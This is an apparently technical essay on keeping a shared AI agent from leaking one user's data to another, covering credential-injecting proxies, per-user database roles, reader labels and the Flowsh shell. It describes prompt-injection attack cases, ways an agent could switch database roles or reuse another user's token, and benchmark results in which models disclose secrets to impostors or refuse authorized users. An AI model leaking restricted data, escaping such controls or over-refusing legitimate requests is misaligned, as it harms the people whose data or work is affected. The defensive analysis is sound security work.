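Google's security staff have proposed a system that makes both of these checks. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026), published in May, describes a design that decides whether to allow each action on each piece of data, for people as well as agents. Fixed rules set a minimum level of security. An AI system adds further checks, using what it has learned about people's jobs, their current work and the sensitivity of the data. It does much of this reasoning in advance, because a model would be too slow to do it all during each request.

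Their main example is SalesGenie, an agent that may read sales reports:

1. A salesperson prompts SalesGenie, which tries to open a highly confidential planning document.
2. Google's older system, BeyondCorp, checks the identities and devices of both the salesperson and the agent, and lets them in.
3. Beyond Zero finds that the document requires a matching work assignment, which the salesperson doesn't have.
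4. The salesperson must confirm having intended the request, and then ask the team that owns the document for approval.
5. If the salesperson fails these steps and a slower analysis finds a suspicious pattern, the system restricts that person's access more widely.

The fourth step would suit Bob's request well. The third is less certain than it looks because its rule is fixed, but an AI may have inferred the facts the rule relies on. If the system misunderstands Bob's job, even a correct rule will give the wrong answer.

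InfoQ (2026) reported mostly skeptical reactions on Hacker News. One commenter wrote, "Non-deterministic access controls are a terrible idea." Others said that decisions based on probabilities are harder to predict, test and audit. Yang and colleagues' results support this point. When they repeated the same 24 forbidden actions, Claude Code's approver missed 13 of them, then 10, then 16.

*Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) says that Google kept fixed rules alongside a model's judgment because a fully dynamic system can be difficult to verify. Google Cloud also lists limits on an agent's powers among its principles. The disagreement is over whether a model's judgment may ever give an agent more access. Valente and Zalewski want a person's or agent's "access bubble" to grow and shrink with the work. In its reply, Cloudflare would set a ceiling on the agent's access at the start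 of a task and let events during the task only reduce that access.

This difference matters when the model makes a mistake. If it can only refuse, a mistaken refusal delays Bob, and a mistaken approval leaves him with access that the fixed rules already gave him. If it can also expand his access, one mistake can show him Alice's data. Google's newer product for customers is closer to the kind that can only refuse. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, November 2026) describes how a judge model in that product can block calls that break a company's rules.

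Adkins and Ramamoorthy say that early versions of Beyond Zero improved the detection of access abuse, but they give no numbers and promise data in later papers. A useful comparison would run real requests that the data's owners had already approved or refused through fixed rules alone, fixed rules with a model that can only refuse, and a system whose model can also expand access. It should include the same request from people with different permissions, repeat each decision several times and let attackers adapt to the refusals. It would need to count the permitted requests that each system blocked as well as the forbidden ones that it allowed. Zhou and Zhang would also count the forbidden actions that remained possible, even if no agent took them.

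Until somebody publishes such a comparison, letting a model refuse access is much better supported than letting it grant access. Beyond Zero has one clear advantage over a command filter, because it checks access to the data. When `npm test` queries the sales table, the harness can check only the text of that command, but the database receives the query and can refuse it, provided the test logs in as Bob.

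## Can credentials be kept out of the shell?

`npm test` logs in to the database with whatever login it finds, so it connects as Bob only if that login is Bob's. The operator can keep it from finding Alice's by leaving no real credentials in the shell. A credential-injecting proxy makes this practical by intercepting network requests outside the sandbox and adding the real credential to each permitted one.

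The proxy can also restore the per-user check that was lost in the shell, because it can identify which sandbox sent a request, and the harness can record which user that sandbox belongs to.

### One request to the ticket system

Suppose Bob has his own sandbox, and the model runs this command there:

`curl -H "Authorization: Bearer TICKET_TOKEN" https://tickets.internal/finance/412`

`TICKET_TOKEN` is a placeholder. The sandbox contains only those words and no token.

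1. The chat service has already told the harness that Bob posted the message, and the harness has recorded that this sandbox is his.
2. The command sends its request. The sandbox's network rules leave only one way out, through the proxy.
3. The proxy identifies the sandbox and looks up its owner.
4. The proxy compares the request's destination, method (here `GET`, which reads data) and path with Bob's rules.
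5. If a credential rule matches, the proxy replaces the placeholder with Bob's token and forwards the request. If the destination is only on a list of permitted sites, such as public documentation, the proxy forwards the request without a credential. It blocks anything else.
6. The ticket system receives Bob's token and refuses to show him the finance ticket.

The same command in Alice's sandbox would return the ticket, because the proxy would add her token.

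The third step has to be reliable, since Bob would get Alice's token if his sandbox could pass for hers. Centaur gives each sandbox its own proxy and uses network rules to stop the sandbox from connecting to any other proxy. In *Aegis OS* (2026), a sandbox can see the connection points of other agents' proxies, so each sandbox must also present its own random token whenever it connects.

A stolen placeholder is of little use because Centaur's proxy replaces it with the real credential only in requests to a particular host, and only in a particular place, such as the `Authorization` header. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes 16 probes of a similar design, all with the expected result. A program that held no key could still make an authenticated request to GitHub. A search of its 20 environment variables and 12 likely credential locations found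 no secrets. These probes are good evidence that the key stayed outside the sandbox, but they didn't test whether one user could use another's key.

Keeping the key outside the shell also helps when a command avoids the usual checks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) ranks three defenses against tools that bypass its gateway. The weakest is scanning configuration files for such tools, the next is blocking other network routes, and the strongest is keeping all secrets on the gateway. The gateway replaces a placeholder with the real secret only after it has authorized the call, so a tool that bypasses it has no credentials to log in with.

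However, an attacker who controls the agent can still send requests through the proxy. Paradigm's *Open Sourcing Centaur* acknowledges this, as does *Caging the Agents* (2026) about the proxy for a healthcare company's agents. Limiting which requests the proxy allows therefore matters as much as keeping the credentials secret.

The agent may also find a real key somewhere else. If Alice once saved her token in the code repository by mistake, Bob's command could put that token in the request header. E2B, which hosts sandboxes for agents, handles this by replacing any header with the same name as the one it injects. iron-proxy, the program Centaur uses, can reject requests that lack the placeholder, but according to its README this option is off by default.

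### Claude Tag's Agent Proxy

Anthropic's version is called Agent Proxy. In a channel, each Slack thread has its own sandbox, which holds no credentials. Anthropic describes three outcomes for a request that leaves it:

| What the request matches | What Agent Proxy does |
|---|---|
| A rule for a credential | Fetches the credential from a separate store, attaches it and forwards the request |
| Only a list of permitted hosts | Forwards the request without a credential |
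| Nothing | Blocks the request |

Claude Tag sets access per channel, so the proxy gives Alice and Bob the same access in a shared channel unless one of them uses a personal connector.

Pluto Security, which sells security for AI tools, tested the blocking by asking Claude to contact a server that no rule permitted. The proxy blocked both a shell command and Claude's web-page reader, and Anthropic's log recorded the blocked shell request with the Slack user, channel and thread. Pluto's favorable verdict on this part of the design is fairly credible, because its business depends on companies worrying about such products.

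The log was less complete than the blocking because it leaves out Git and MCP traffic. When Claude created a GitHub issue for the researchers, no entry appeared in the log. GitHub requests go through another proxy, which allows access only to the channel's repositories and some public ones. To find out who asked for a code change, an administrator has to match GitHub's log with the Slack thread.

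### Centaur's grants

The June 2026 design sketch that proposed Centaur's channel rule, part of Centaur's *Advanced Permissioning*, also gives the format of a grant:

`grant := (principal, secret_ref, scope, conditions)`

The secret stays in a vault, and the grant contains only a reference to it. The scope is an ordered list of rules for requests, and the conditions can require a second login factor. A grant for Bob might look like this:

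```yaml
principal: user:bob
secret_ref: ticket_system_key
scope:
  http:
    - deny:  GET https://tickets.internal/finance/**
    - allow: GET https://tickets.internal/**
    - deny:  '*'
```

The proxy reads the rules from the top and applies the first one that matches. Bob can read most tickets, but the first line blocks the finance project. If somebody swapped the first two lines, he could read finance tickets too. A request that matches no rule fails anyway, so the last line only makes that default explicit.

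`ticket_system_key` can be an administrator's key with access to everything. This is useful for the old services that can't issue a token for Bob, because the proxy can apply different rules to Alice and Bob while using one shared key for both. It has the same drawbacks as an MCP server with a shared key, because permissions are duplicated and the service's log records both users under a single account.

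This was only a plan in June. Centaur's *Deploying in Production* told operators that the whole deployment shared one vault and any thread could use any credential in it. By default, the proxy also let sandboxes connect to any host.

Centaur 2.0 came out about two months after the first release in May. Paradigm says this version gives each sandbox its own identity and enforces the new rules for direct messages and channels at the network boundary. So the separation between users and channels has shipped, but Paradigm doesn't mention the sketch's ordered rules or database roles in its announcement.

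### The same database command for Alice and Bob

PostgreSQL has its own network protocol, so a proxy that supports only web requests can't handle `psql`. iron-proxy has an experimental component for PostgreSQL. According to iron-proxy's *Changelog*, the component logs in with a shared account and then switches to a role, which is PostgreSQL's term for an account or group with its own permissions.

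An administrator could prepare the revenue database like this:

```sql
CREATE ROLE alice_readonly;
CREATE ROLE bob_readonly;
GRANT SELECT ON sales TO alice_readonly;
GRANT alice_readonly, bob_readonly TO gateway;
```

Only Alice's role may read the sales table. `gateway` is the account that the proxy logs in with, and the last line lets it switch to either role. Alice and Bob each have a sandbox with its own proxy, and the harness writes the right role into that proxy's configuration. Both of them ask for last quarter's revenue by month, and in both sandboxes the model runs:

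`psql -h proxy -d revenue -c "SELECT month, sum(amount) FROM sales WHERE quarter = '2026Q3' GROUP BY month"`

| | Alice's sandbox | Bob's sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Password that `psql` finds | One that works only at her proxy | One that works only at his proxy |
| Account the proxy logs in with | `gateway` | `gateway` |
| What the proxy sends first | `SET ROLE "alice_readonly"` | `SET ROLE "bob_readonly"` |
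| The database's answer | Three monthly totals | `permission denied for table sales` |

The wording of the command no longer matters, because a query hidden in a test script goes through the same proxy and runs under the same role. PostgREST, which puts a web interface in front of PostgreSQL, already switches to the authenticated user's role for each request, according to its *Database Authorization*.

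Sometimes Bob is allowed to see only part of a table, such as the sales in his own region. PostgreSQL can enforce this with *Row Security Policies*, which restrict the rows that each user's queries return. But the database would add up only the rows Bob is allowed to see and return no error, and the model might present the result as the company's revenue. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) warns that silently dropping the forbidden part of a request gives a plausible but misleading answer. It recommends refusing the request, explaining what is missing or asking the user to narrow the question.

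### Why the agent must not choose the database role

`gateway` can become either user, so anyone who can change the role during a session can become Alice. If the harness only ran `SET ROLE bob_readonly` before handing the open session to the shell, the model could then run `SET ROLE alice_readonly`.

iron-proxy therefore examines each statement and rejects attempts to change the role. These include `SET ROLE`, `RESET ROLE` (which would return the session to `gateway`) and a function called `set_config` that can have the same effect. It also rejects `DO` blocks, whose code it can't inspect.

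This is a list of forbidden statements, and like the command filters in the previous section, it can miss some. A function stored in the database could contain a role change that isn't visible in the query that calls it. A separate database account for each person, with the password kept in that person's proxy, would be safer. Bob's account would have no permission to switch to Alice's, so a missed statement wouldn't help him.

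A configuration mistake could also undo the separation. Many companies use PgBouncer, which lets several clients share database connections. In some of its modes, consecutive queries from one client may use different connections, so Bob's query could run on a connection where the proxy hasn't set his role. iron-proxy requires the mode that keeps each client on one connection for the whole session.

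The other mistake is to let Alice and Bob share a proxy. According to iron-proxy's *Changelog*, all clients in a later version of the database component use the same password, and the database name that a client sends determines its role. If one proxy had entries for both Alice and Bob, Bob's command could get Alice's role by sending the database name for her entry.

### What the proxy can and can't inspect

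Most web traffic is encrypted between the program and the service. *Connecting Agents*, from the authorization company Permit.io, explains that a proxy that only forwards this traffic can't see a request's path or body, or add a credential. To do either, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic. It presents its own certificate in place of the ticket system's, reads and changes the request, and encrypts it again for the ticket system. Programs in the sandbox accept this certificate only if the operator has told them to trust the proxy's certificate authority.

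Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes this setup for the company's Hermes agent and calls the authority's private key the most sensitive file. Anyone who stole the key and could redirect the sandbox's traffic could pose as the proxy. iron-proxy's simplest configuration directs traffic to the proxy by answering every address lookup with the proxy's address, but a program can bypass the proxy by connecting directly to a numeric address. A firewall that permits connections only to the proxy prevents this.

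Each protocol other than HTTP needs its own adapter. Agent Proxy has no such adapters, so the `psql` command above wouldn't work in a Claude Tag channel. Anthropic's *Network requirements* tells companies to put an HTTP interface in front of such a database. For SSH, the usual protocol for running commands on another machine, *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) uses a trusted broker to perform the action, so the agent never uses the key directly.

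Even some web requests contain no password for the proxy to replace. Amazon's cloud services, for example, expect a signature that the program calculates from a secret key. Anthropic lets the program sign with a fake key, and Agent Proxy then replaces that signature with one made from the real key. iron-proxy can do the same, but the Hermes setup doesn't cover such requests, so if an operator supplies Amazon keys there, the sandbox holds the real ones.

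A rule about paths can also miss what a request does. Many data warehouses accept every query at one address and put the SQL in the body, so a query that counts repositories and one that lists the largest contracts have the same destination, method and path. Anthropic tells administrators that path and method rules control which interfaces Claude can call, but not which records come back. It tells them to limit the account's own permissions as well.

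iron-proxy can check the arguments of MCP calls, which are in the body. It can also ask a language model to judge a request, though the model can only refuse requests that the fixed rules allow. But by default, the components that inspect request bodies get only the first mebibyte (about a million bytes), and the proxy forwards the rest unchecked.

Cloud storage causes a further problem because one host may serve all of a provider's customers. A rule that permits `storage.googleapis.com` doesn't by itself distinguish the company's files from a stranger's. Anthropic recommends also setting limits in the cloud provider's own permissions. A permitted request may also return a new credential, which the command could save and use later. For Google Cloud connections, Anthropic offers a setting that blocks many such requests, including those that create access tokens or read stored secrets.

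The proxy is an attractive target because it can use every secret it serves. Agent Proxy reduces this risk by keeping credentials in a separate store and fetching them when needed. Centaur's separate proxies keep a break-in at one from spreading to another, although in June they all used the same vault. For a shared agent, it's better if Bob's proxy can fetch only Bob's credentials, so that someone who breaks into it can't get Alice's.

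### Local files and Strands Shell

The proxy can't protect `/work/revenue_q3.csv`, because reading a file on the sandbox's own disk sends nothing over the network. The operator still needs the file isolation described earlier. Anthropic similarly advises companies that run Claude's sandboxes on their own machines to put only data there that everyone who can start a session is allowed to read.

Strands Shell, from Amazon's open-source Strands Agents project, is a simulated shell that runs inside the application's process. Its commands never start programs on the machine. Requests to read a file, contact a website or use a credential all go through the same component, called the Kernel (unrelated to the operating system's kernel), which applies the operator's policy.

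Strands Agents' *Strands Shell Security Model* describes a shell that starts with no files, network access or credentials. The operator adds folders one by one, preferably as copies so that the agent can't change the originals, and ties each credential to a URL prefix. The Kernel adds the credential only to the first request and removes it if the site redirects the command elsewhere, so that a crafted redirect can't send the credential to a page that records it.

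Bob's Strands shell could contain the team's documents and Bob's ticket-system credential, but not Alice's report. But the shell can't run ordinary programs such as `psql` or `npm`, so a coding agent couldn't do much of its work there.

Strands Agents describes this as "a mediation layer, not a hardened sandbox." Each shell should have a single owner, and the design isn't meant to let agents that don't trust each other share one. The developers advise putting each shell in a container or a small virtual machine if hostile customers may run their own code.

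### When two people share a sandbox

The proxy can identify the sandbox a request comes from, but not the user it is for. If Alice and Bob share a sandbox, having the harness change its recorded owner each time a message arrives can expose Alice's data to Bob. Suppose Bob's request starts a script that requests the finance report from the ticket system once a minute. The ticket system rejects each request until Alice messages the agent and the harness changes the owner to her. The script's next request then carries her token, and the script saves the report in a folder that Bob's later commands can read.

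This can happen by accident, since an agent may easily leave a retry loop running after a failed request. To prevent it, the harness would have to stop every process and clear the files whenever a different person spoke, which is most of what it would take to give Alice and Bob separate sandboxes.

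## Who may see what the agent has read?

Separate sandboxes and proxies can stop Bob's commands from fetching the revenue figures, but they don't control where the figures go after Alice's commands have fetched them. When Alice asks in the team channel for last quarter's total, one copy stays in the conversation, the agent may save another in the team's shared folder, and the harness may cache the answer to avoid rerunning the query.

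If Bob then asks for the same figure, the agent can answer from any of these copies without sending a request that the database could refuse. Cloudflare calls reusing Alice's answer for Bob "an authorization bug, not a performance optimization." Zhou and Zhang point out that a cached result can remain after the user who requested it loses access to the source. They also note that permission to read a document doesn't necessarily include permission to pass it on.

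The missing check is on the audience, meaning everyone who can read what the agent writes in a given place. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) gives the example of a finance chief who deploys an agent in a Slack channel with their own credentials. When a junior analyst asks about the compensation budget, the agent opens files that the finance chief is allowed to open and reveals the chief executive's salary to the whole channel.

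Kolhe, who works on agent security at Okta, proposes calculating what every member of the audience may read and giving the agent a token for only that data before it retrieves anything. The agent then never fetches the salary, so it doesn't have to be removed from the answer. The salary example is a scenario from an OpenID Foundation paper, not an actual leak. Kolhe also cites four serious vulnerabilities from 2025, but three let an outside attacker obtain data and the fourth let an attacker impersonate a user. They show that products often failed to check who received their output or who was asking, but not how often colleagues learn restricted information from a shared agent.

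### Cloudflare's open problem

Cloudflare's August 2026 paper on agent access describes almost the same situation as Bob and Alice's: an agent summarizes a thread using a source that only one of two users may read, and then the other user asks it a question. Cloudflare writes that it is "not comfortable saying that multiplayer access control can be built end to end" today. Existing tokens can identify the user and the agent on each request, but they don't carry an individual item's permissions through retrieval, the model's context, the written answer, the cache and delivery. Cloudflare knows of no widely deployed system that covers the whole chain. This admission is credible because Cloudflare sells access-control products and would have gained from claiming to have such a system.

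Cloudflare names two fallbacks. One is to isolate each user's work, so that Bob's agent never receives what Alice's agent has read. This also withholds information that Bob is entitled to. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of a fact shared in a group that included Bob. The agent should be able to use that fact in a private conversation with Bob, but it couldn't if each user and conversation had a separate memory.

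The other fallback is to let the agent use only what everyone it serves may read. Kolhe proposes this, and Anthropic tells cautious administrators to set up a channel this way. Alice then can't use the revenue figures in the team channel, even for work that would never show them to Bob.

### Can the model keep the secret itself?

A much simpler approach would be to tell the model who may see what and rely on it to follow those rules. Yang, Zhu and colleagues tested this on 26 models in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026). In each of 216 scenarios, the prompt contains a restricted resource and a list of the people who may see it. The model has to give those people the full content and refuse everyone else. Another model plays the users, some of whom falsely claim to be authorized, invent an emergency or pretend to have a different role.

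The privacy score is the percentage of unauthorized users the model refused, and the utility score is the percentage of authorized users who got the content.

| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol rarely disclosed content to unauthorized users, but it failed to provide it to about two in five authorized users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the opposite mistake, disclosing content to users who weren't entitled to it. GLM-5.3 did well on both measures, so protecting content and serving authorized users don't always conflict, but it still disclosed content to about one in fifty unauthorized users.

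Privacy was often worse in longer conversations. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. In one transcript, the older Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request but later revealed the secret identifier while still saying that it couldn't give access to the vault. It had applied the rule to the vault but not to the information inside.

To find out whether having several people in the conversation caused the problems, the researchers reran the scenarios for four models with only one person speaking. All four served authorized users better in these conversations, GPT-5.2 by 39 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also leaked less when it was alone with an attacker, but the other three leaked more. GPT-5.2 leaked in 32% of the one-person conversations and in none of the original ones, perhaps because legitimate users in the original ones kept reminding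 it of the policy. Private conversations are therefore not always safer than shared ones, at least for this kind of attack.

The scenarios are synthetic, and newer models have replaced several of those tested. The study also scores the reply to each user separately, so it doesn't measure what happens when the agent correctly answers Alice in a place where Bob can read the answer.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that works for one user and writes to somebody else, such as a manager, a colleague or a customer. Each of its 125 scenarios normally has four pieces of information that the message needs and four that the recipient shouldn't get. Nobody tells the agent which are which, so it has to infer this from the situation.

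Across nine models, between 15.8% and 50.9% of messages disclosed at least one sensitive item. DeepSeek-R1 leaked least often, but it also left out nearly half of the information the recipient needed. Grok-3 included 95% of the needed information but leaked most often. Asking GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information reduced its leak rate from 27.8% to 21.3% of messages, but also reduced the share of needed information it included from 93% to 81%. When the user listed relevant sources without first removing the sensitive ones, GPT-5's leak rate nearly doubled.

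These models are older than most that Yang and colleagues tested, and another model judged the messages; its judgments matched people's 83–91% of the time. The scenarios also have only one user. The results suggest that a model shouldn't have to infer a company's rules. With an explicit list of authorized people, as in the study by Yang and colleagues, a model may do much better, but it still makes mistakes that an ordinary access-control list wouldn't.

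One could add a check on the finished answer. *Harness-MU* (2026) describes a harness that searches every outgoing reply for known secret text and replaces any reply that contains it with a refusal. This would catch the quarterly total if the model repeated it exactly, but not the monthly average, because dividing the total by three produces a number that isn't in the known secret text.

### Labels that name the readers

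To deal with the monthly average, the software has to record where the number came from. An information-flow label is a mark on data that passes to whatever is derived from it. A reader label is the kind that lists the people who may read the data. Let $R(x)$ be the set of permitted readers of item $x$. If the agent uses $x$ and $y$ to produce $z$, then:

$$R(z)=R(x)\cap R(y)$$

If $V$ is the set of people who will receive $z$, the agent may release it only if:

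$$V\subseteq R(z)$$

So every recipient has to be a permitted reader of everything that went into the answer. Suppose Carol, who works in finance, joins Alice and Bob's channel, and the agent has three items:

| Item | Permitted readers |
|---|---|
| Quarterly revenue | Alice, Carol |
| Number of support tickets | Alice, Bob, Carol |
| Cloud hosting bill | Alice, Bob |

Alice asks for revenue per support ticket. The readers of the result are:

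$$\{\text{Alice},\text{Carol}\}\cap\{\text{Alice},\text{Bob},\text{Carol}\}=\{\text{Alice},\text{Carol}\}$$

The agent may send it to Carol privately, but it may not post it in the channel, because Bob is there. Alice then asks what share of revenue goes on hosting:

$$\{\text{Alice},\text{Carol}\}\cap\{\text{Alice},\text{Bob}\}=\{\text{Alice}\}$$

Only Alice may see this answer, even though Bob and Carol may each read one of the two inputs. If Bob knows the hosting bill and learns that it is 4% of revenue, he can work out the revenue.

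The rule also needs an accurate list of recipients. If new members of a channel can read old messages, the audience includes people who haven't joined yet, and a check made when the agent posts can't identify them.

### What to keep out of the model's context

It's hard to know which parts of a conversation influenced a model's answer. The cautious assumption is that all of them did, so only people allowed to read everything in the context may see the answer. For example, once the context includes Alice's revenue figures, which Bob may not see, the agent can't even tell Bob which software tests failed.

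The harness can avoid this by removing the figures before it sends the model a question from Bob. Liu describes a memory that works this way for a personal agent that talks to its owner and to other people. The software labels each stored item with the people who were present when the agent learned it. Before each call to the model, it identifies who is in the conversation and includes an item only if everyone there is allowed to read it. If it can't tell who is present, it includes only public items. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) uses a similar rule and identifies an audience by its members instead of its channel, so a fact from one channel can reappear in another with the same people.

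Liu tested the design on 10,000 artificial histories of group conversations. No forbidden item entered any of the 200,000 contexts that the software assembled, whereas a search that ignored the audience put forbidden items in 82% of its contexts. Software that excludes forbidden items by rule should let none through unless it has a bug. A more informative result is that the restricted search also found more of the permitted items, because forbidden ones no longer took up space among the five results.

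A team would have to change two things in Liu's design. The first is the owner's right to read everything, since Alice and Bob's agent has no such owner. The second is the labels, which record who was present, even if some of them weren't entitled to know. If Alice pastes the revenue total into the channel by mistake, Bob will be labeled a permitted reader from then on. For a query result, the label should come from the database's permissions instead.

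### Flowsh

Labels are harder to maintain in a shell, because a command can read many files without naming them. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, present a shell that observes what each command reads and labels the results accordingly. It works like this:

1. The harness passes Flowsh a command and the label of the agent's current context.
2. Flowsh starts the command in a new bubblewrap sandbox, where it can reach the outside only through files and a network connection that Flowsh monitors.
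3. A monitor in the kernel records every file that the command, or any program it starts, opens for reading. Flowsh combines the labels of those files with the command's own label.
4. A proxy checks each network request before sending it. If the label doesn't permit the destination, the request never leaves. The agent can ask the user for approval and run the command again.
5. Changes to files go into a temporary layer. When the command ends, Flowsh either applies them or asks the user to accept or reject them all together.
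6. Flowsh puts the final label on the command's output and on every file it changed. It stores the label with the file, so a command that reads the file next week inherits the same restrictions.

If `npm test` opens Alice's saved revenue report, the test's output carries the report's label, even though the command itself doesn't mention revenue. The command filters couldn't do this. Flowsh doesn't have to predict a command's effects because it holds them back until it has determined what the command read.

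Flowsh also records whether data came from a trusted source. In the tests, a command could contact a server if the server was allowed to read everything the command had read, or if all of that data was trusted. The second condition makes sense for a single user, because if no untrusted text was involved, an attacker's hidden instructions can't have caused the request, and the user presumably wanted it.

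The policy would leave a serious gap in a shared agent. If both Alice's report and Bob's message count as trusted, a command run for Bob could send the report to any server he named. An operator can remove the second condition, but Kim and colleagues say this may require more approvals, and their results don't measure how many.

### How Flowsh performed

The researchers used Terminal-Bench, a public set of 89 tasks for agents with a shell, and wrote 17 office tasks of their own, such as scheduling meetings from emails and fixing reported bugs. They also made 19 attack cases by hiding instructions in the emails, web pages and other material that the agent had to read. GPT-6.2 Sol ran each task and attack case three times with each defense.

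In one setting, an ideal approver rejected every action that an attack had caused and accepted everything else. In the other, nobody could approve anything. The numbers in parentheses are approval requests per completed task:

| Defense | Office tasks completed, with approver | Terminal-Bench completed, with approver | Office tasks completed, no approver | Successful attacks, no approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
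| Lax sandbox | 96.1% (6.7) | 77.5% (9.7) | 94.1% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% (5.7) | 64.4% (10.0) | 76.5% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% (0) | 1.9% (0) | 47.1% | 0 of 39 |
| Labels without shell monitoring | 60.8% (1.8) | 67.8% (9.4) | 35.3% | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% (1.2) | 67.8% (0.4) | 58.8% | 0 of 40 |

Compared with the lax sandbox, Flowsh asked for 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed office task and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench. Its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower on office tasks and 9.7 points lower on Terminal-Bench. Some of that loss comes from a limitation of the prototype, which stops all of a command's processes when the command ends. In 21 of Flowsh's 86 failed Terminal-Bench runs, the task needed a program to keep running in the background.

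The comparison slightly favors Flowsh, because the researchers made the lax sandbox ask for approval before every shell command, even one that only read a file. Compared with labels that ignore what happens inside the shell, Flowsh reduced approvals for office work only from 1.8 to 1.2, but it completed many more of the tasks. On Terminal-Bench, Flowsh needed far fewer approvals than any sandbox that completed many tasks.

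Without an approver, none of the 40 attacks succeeded against Flowsh. This result is strong because the researchers assumed that the attacker controlled everything the model wrote once the hidden instructions reached it, so the result doesn't depend on the model resisting them. With the ideal approver, no attack succeeded against any of the defenses, so those runs don't distinguish between them. A real approver would make mistakes, and Kim and colleagues didn't test whether seeing a command's effects helps people decide.

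Flowsh did worst on tasks that combined confidential data with untrusted material, a combination that is common in office work. Without an approver, the agent completed 6 of 27 such runs, compared with all 24 of the other office runs. In one failed run, the agent had found a meeting date in an email that the invitees weren't allowed to read. It asked the user to confirm the date instead of sending the invitation.

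Every task in the experiments had one person, called "User", who gave all the instructions. Other people and groups appeared only as permitted readers or recipients, and the standard label functions add "User" to every list of readers. The tests provide good evidence that labels can follow data through a shell and stop an outsider from stealing it, but they don't show that Flowsh can serve Alice and Bob from the same shell. To do that, the harness would have to identify each requester, compare the label on every answer with the members of the channel, and handle approvals from people with different rights.

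### Labels that leave nothing to share

The main objection to reader labels is that intersecting them can only remove people. As an agent reads more, the set of people it may tell shrinks, until perhaps only Alice is left. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an answer fails the check on its recipients, further reading cannot make it pass.

Flowsh's conservative labeling makes this worse. It treats every file a command opens as fully read, so the results of a text search through a folder carry the combined labels of all the files in it. If one of them is Alice's report, Bob can't see the results, even if every match came from a public file. Flowsh also gives one label to everything from the same server. A revenue database might have a table of totals that Bob may read and a table of contracts that he may not, but both would get the same label.

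*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests softer labels that estimate how much an answer reveals about each source. For example, "revenue grew" reveals less than the exact total. But a policy still has to authorize any loosening of the restrictions, and somebody has to decide how much Bob may learn.

An agent can also slow the accumulation by reading confidential data outside the main conversation. Kravchenko and colleagues let an agent create a temporary branch that reads the restricted data and returns an answer in a fixed form. The main conversation doesn't inherit the labels of everything the branch read, so the agent could consult Alice's report and still tell Bob about the software tests afterwards. The revenue figure would keep its restrictions, so the agent still couldn't give it to him.

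### Who assigns the readers

Somebody also has to write the labels. The *FLOWSH* researchers wrote them for each task's files, which is practical for 17 tasks but not for a company with millions of documents. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) suggests that the person the data is about could register the permitted readers, or that software could copy them from existing access-control lists. Copying the lists is more realistic for Alice and Bob, since the database already records who may read the sales table.

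A copied label can go out of date, however. If Bob loses access on Tuesday, a file labeled on Monday still lists him as a reader. The harness could instead store a reference to the database's list and look up the current members before each release, but this works only while the original list exists and still applies to the copy. Existing lists can also be too permissive. If the whole company can open a folder because somebody forgot to restrict it, the agent will apply the same access to what it read there.

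Tools that provide no labels are another difficulty. Flowsh treats an unlabeled file as readable only by the user, which is safe but adds to the accumulation. Kravchenko and colleagues instead mark such data as unknown and let the agent continue until it tries to send something that depends on the data. If the permitted readers still can't be determined then, the software blocks the release. This avoids some unnecessary refusals, but someone or something must still decide who may read the data.

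### Who may release the total

Labels depend on where information came from, not on how sensitive it is. The quarterly total is derived from confidential contracts, so only people who may read those contracts may see it, even if the company would be willing to tell Bob the total. Somebody has to make an exception before Bob can see it. Researchers call this declassification, which means releasing restricted data when a policy authorizes it.

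In *APPA*, a person, a fixed rule or a second model can approve one exact release. The approval doesn't change the label or carry over to the next message. A trusted program can also produce a version that more people may read, for instance by removing names. A fixed rule is predictable but has to be written in advance. A person can consider the particular case but will get a lot of requests if the labels are too strict. A model is fast, but it would make the same kind of judgment that went wrong in *CI-Work*.

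Mattermost lets the requester choose whether to share a result or keep it private, which is sensible for a person's own tickets. For the revenue figures, the harness should ask whoever is responsible for them, who may be Carol rather than Alice.

Liu allows an exception for one item and one exact audience, and anything the agent later derives from that item and stores doesn't inherit the exception. If Carol releases the quarterly total to Bob, a stored monthly average would need its own approval, even though Bob could calculate it himself by dividing the total by three. This restriction exists because other derived items could combine the total with data that Carol never meant to release.

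If Bob's team needs the totals every quarter, it would be simpler for Carol to approve them as a category and give Bob access to a table that contains only the totals. The agent can then answer him without reading the contracts and asking permission to share what it found.
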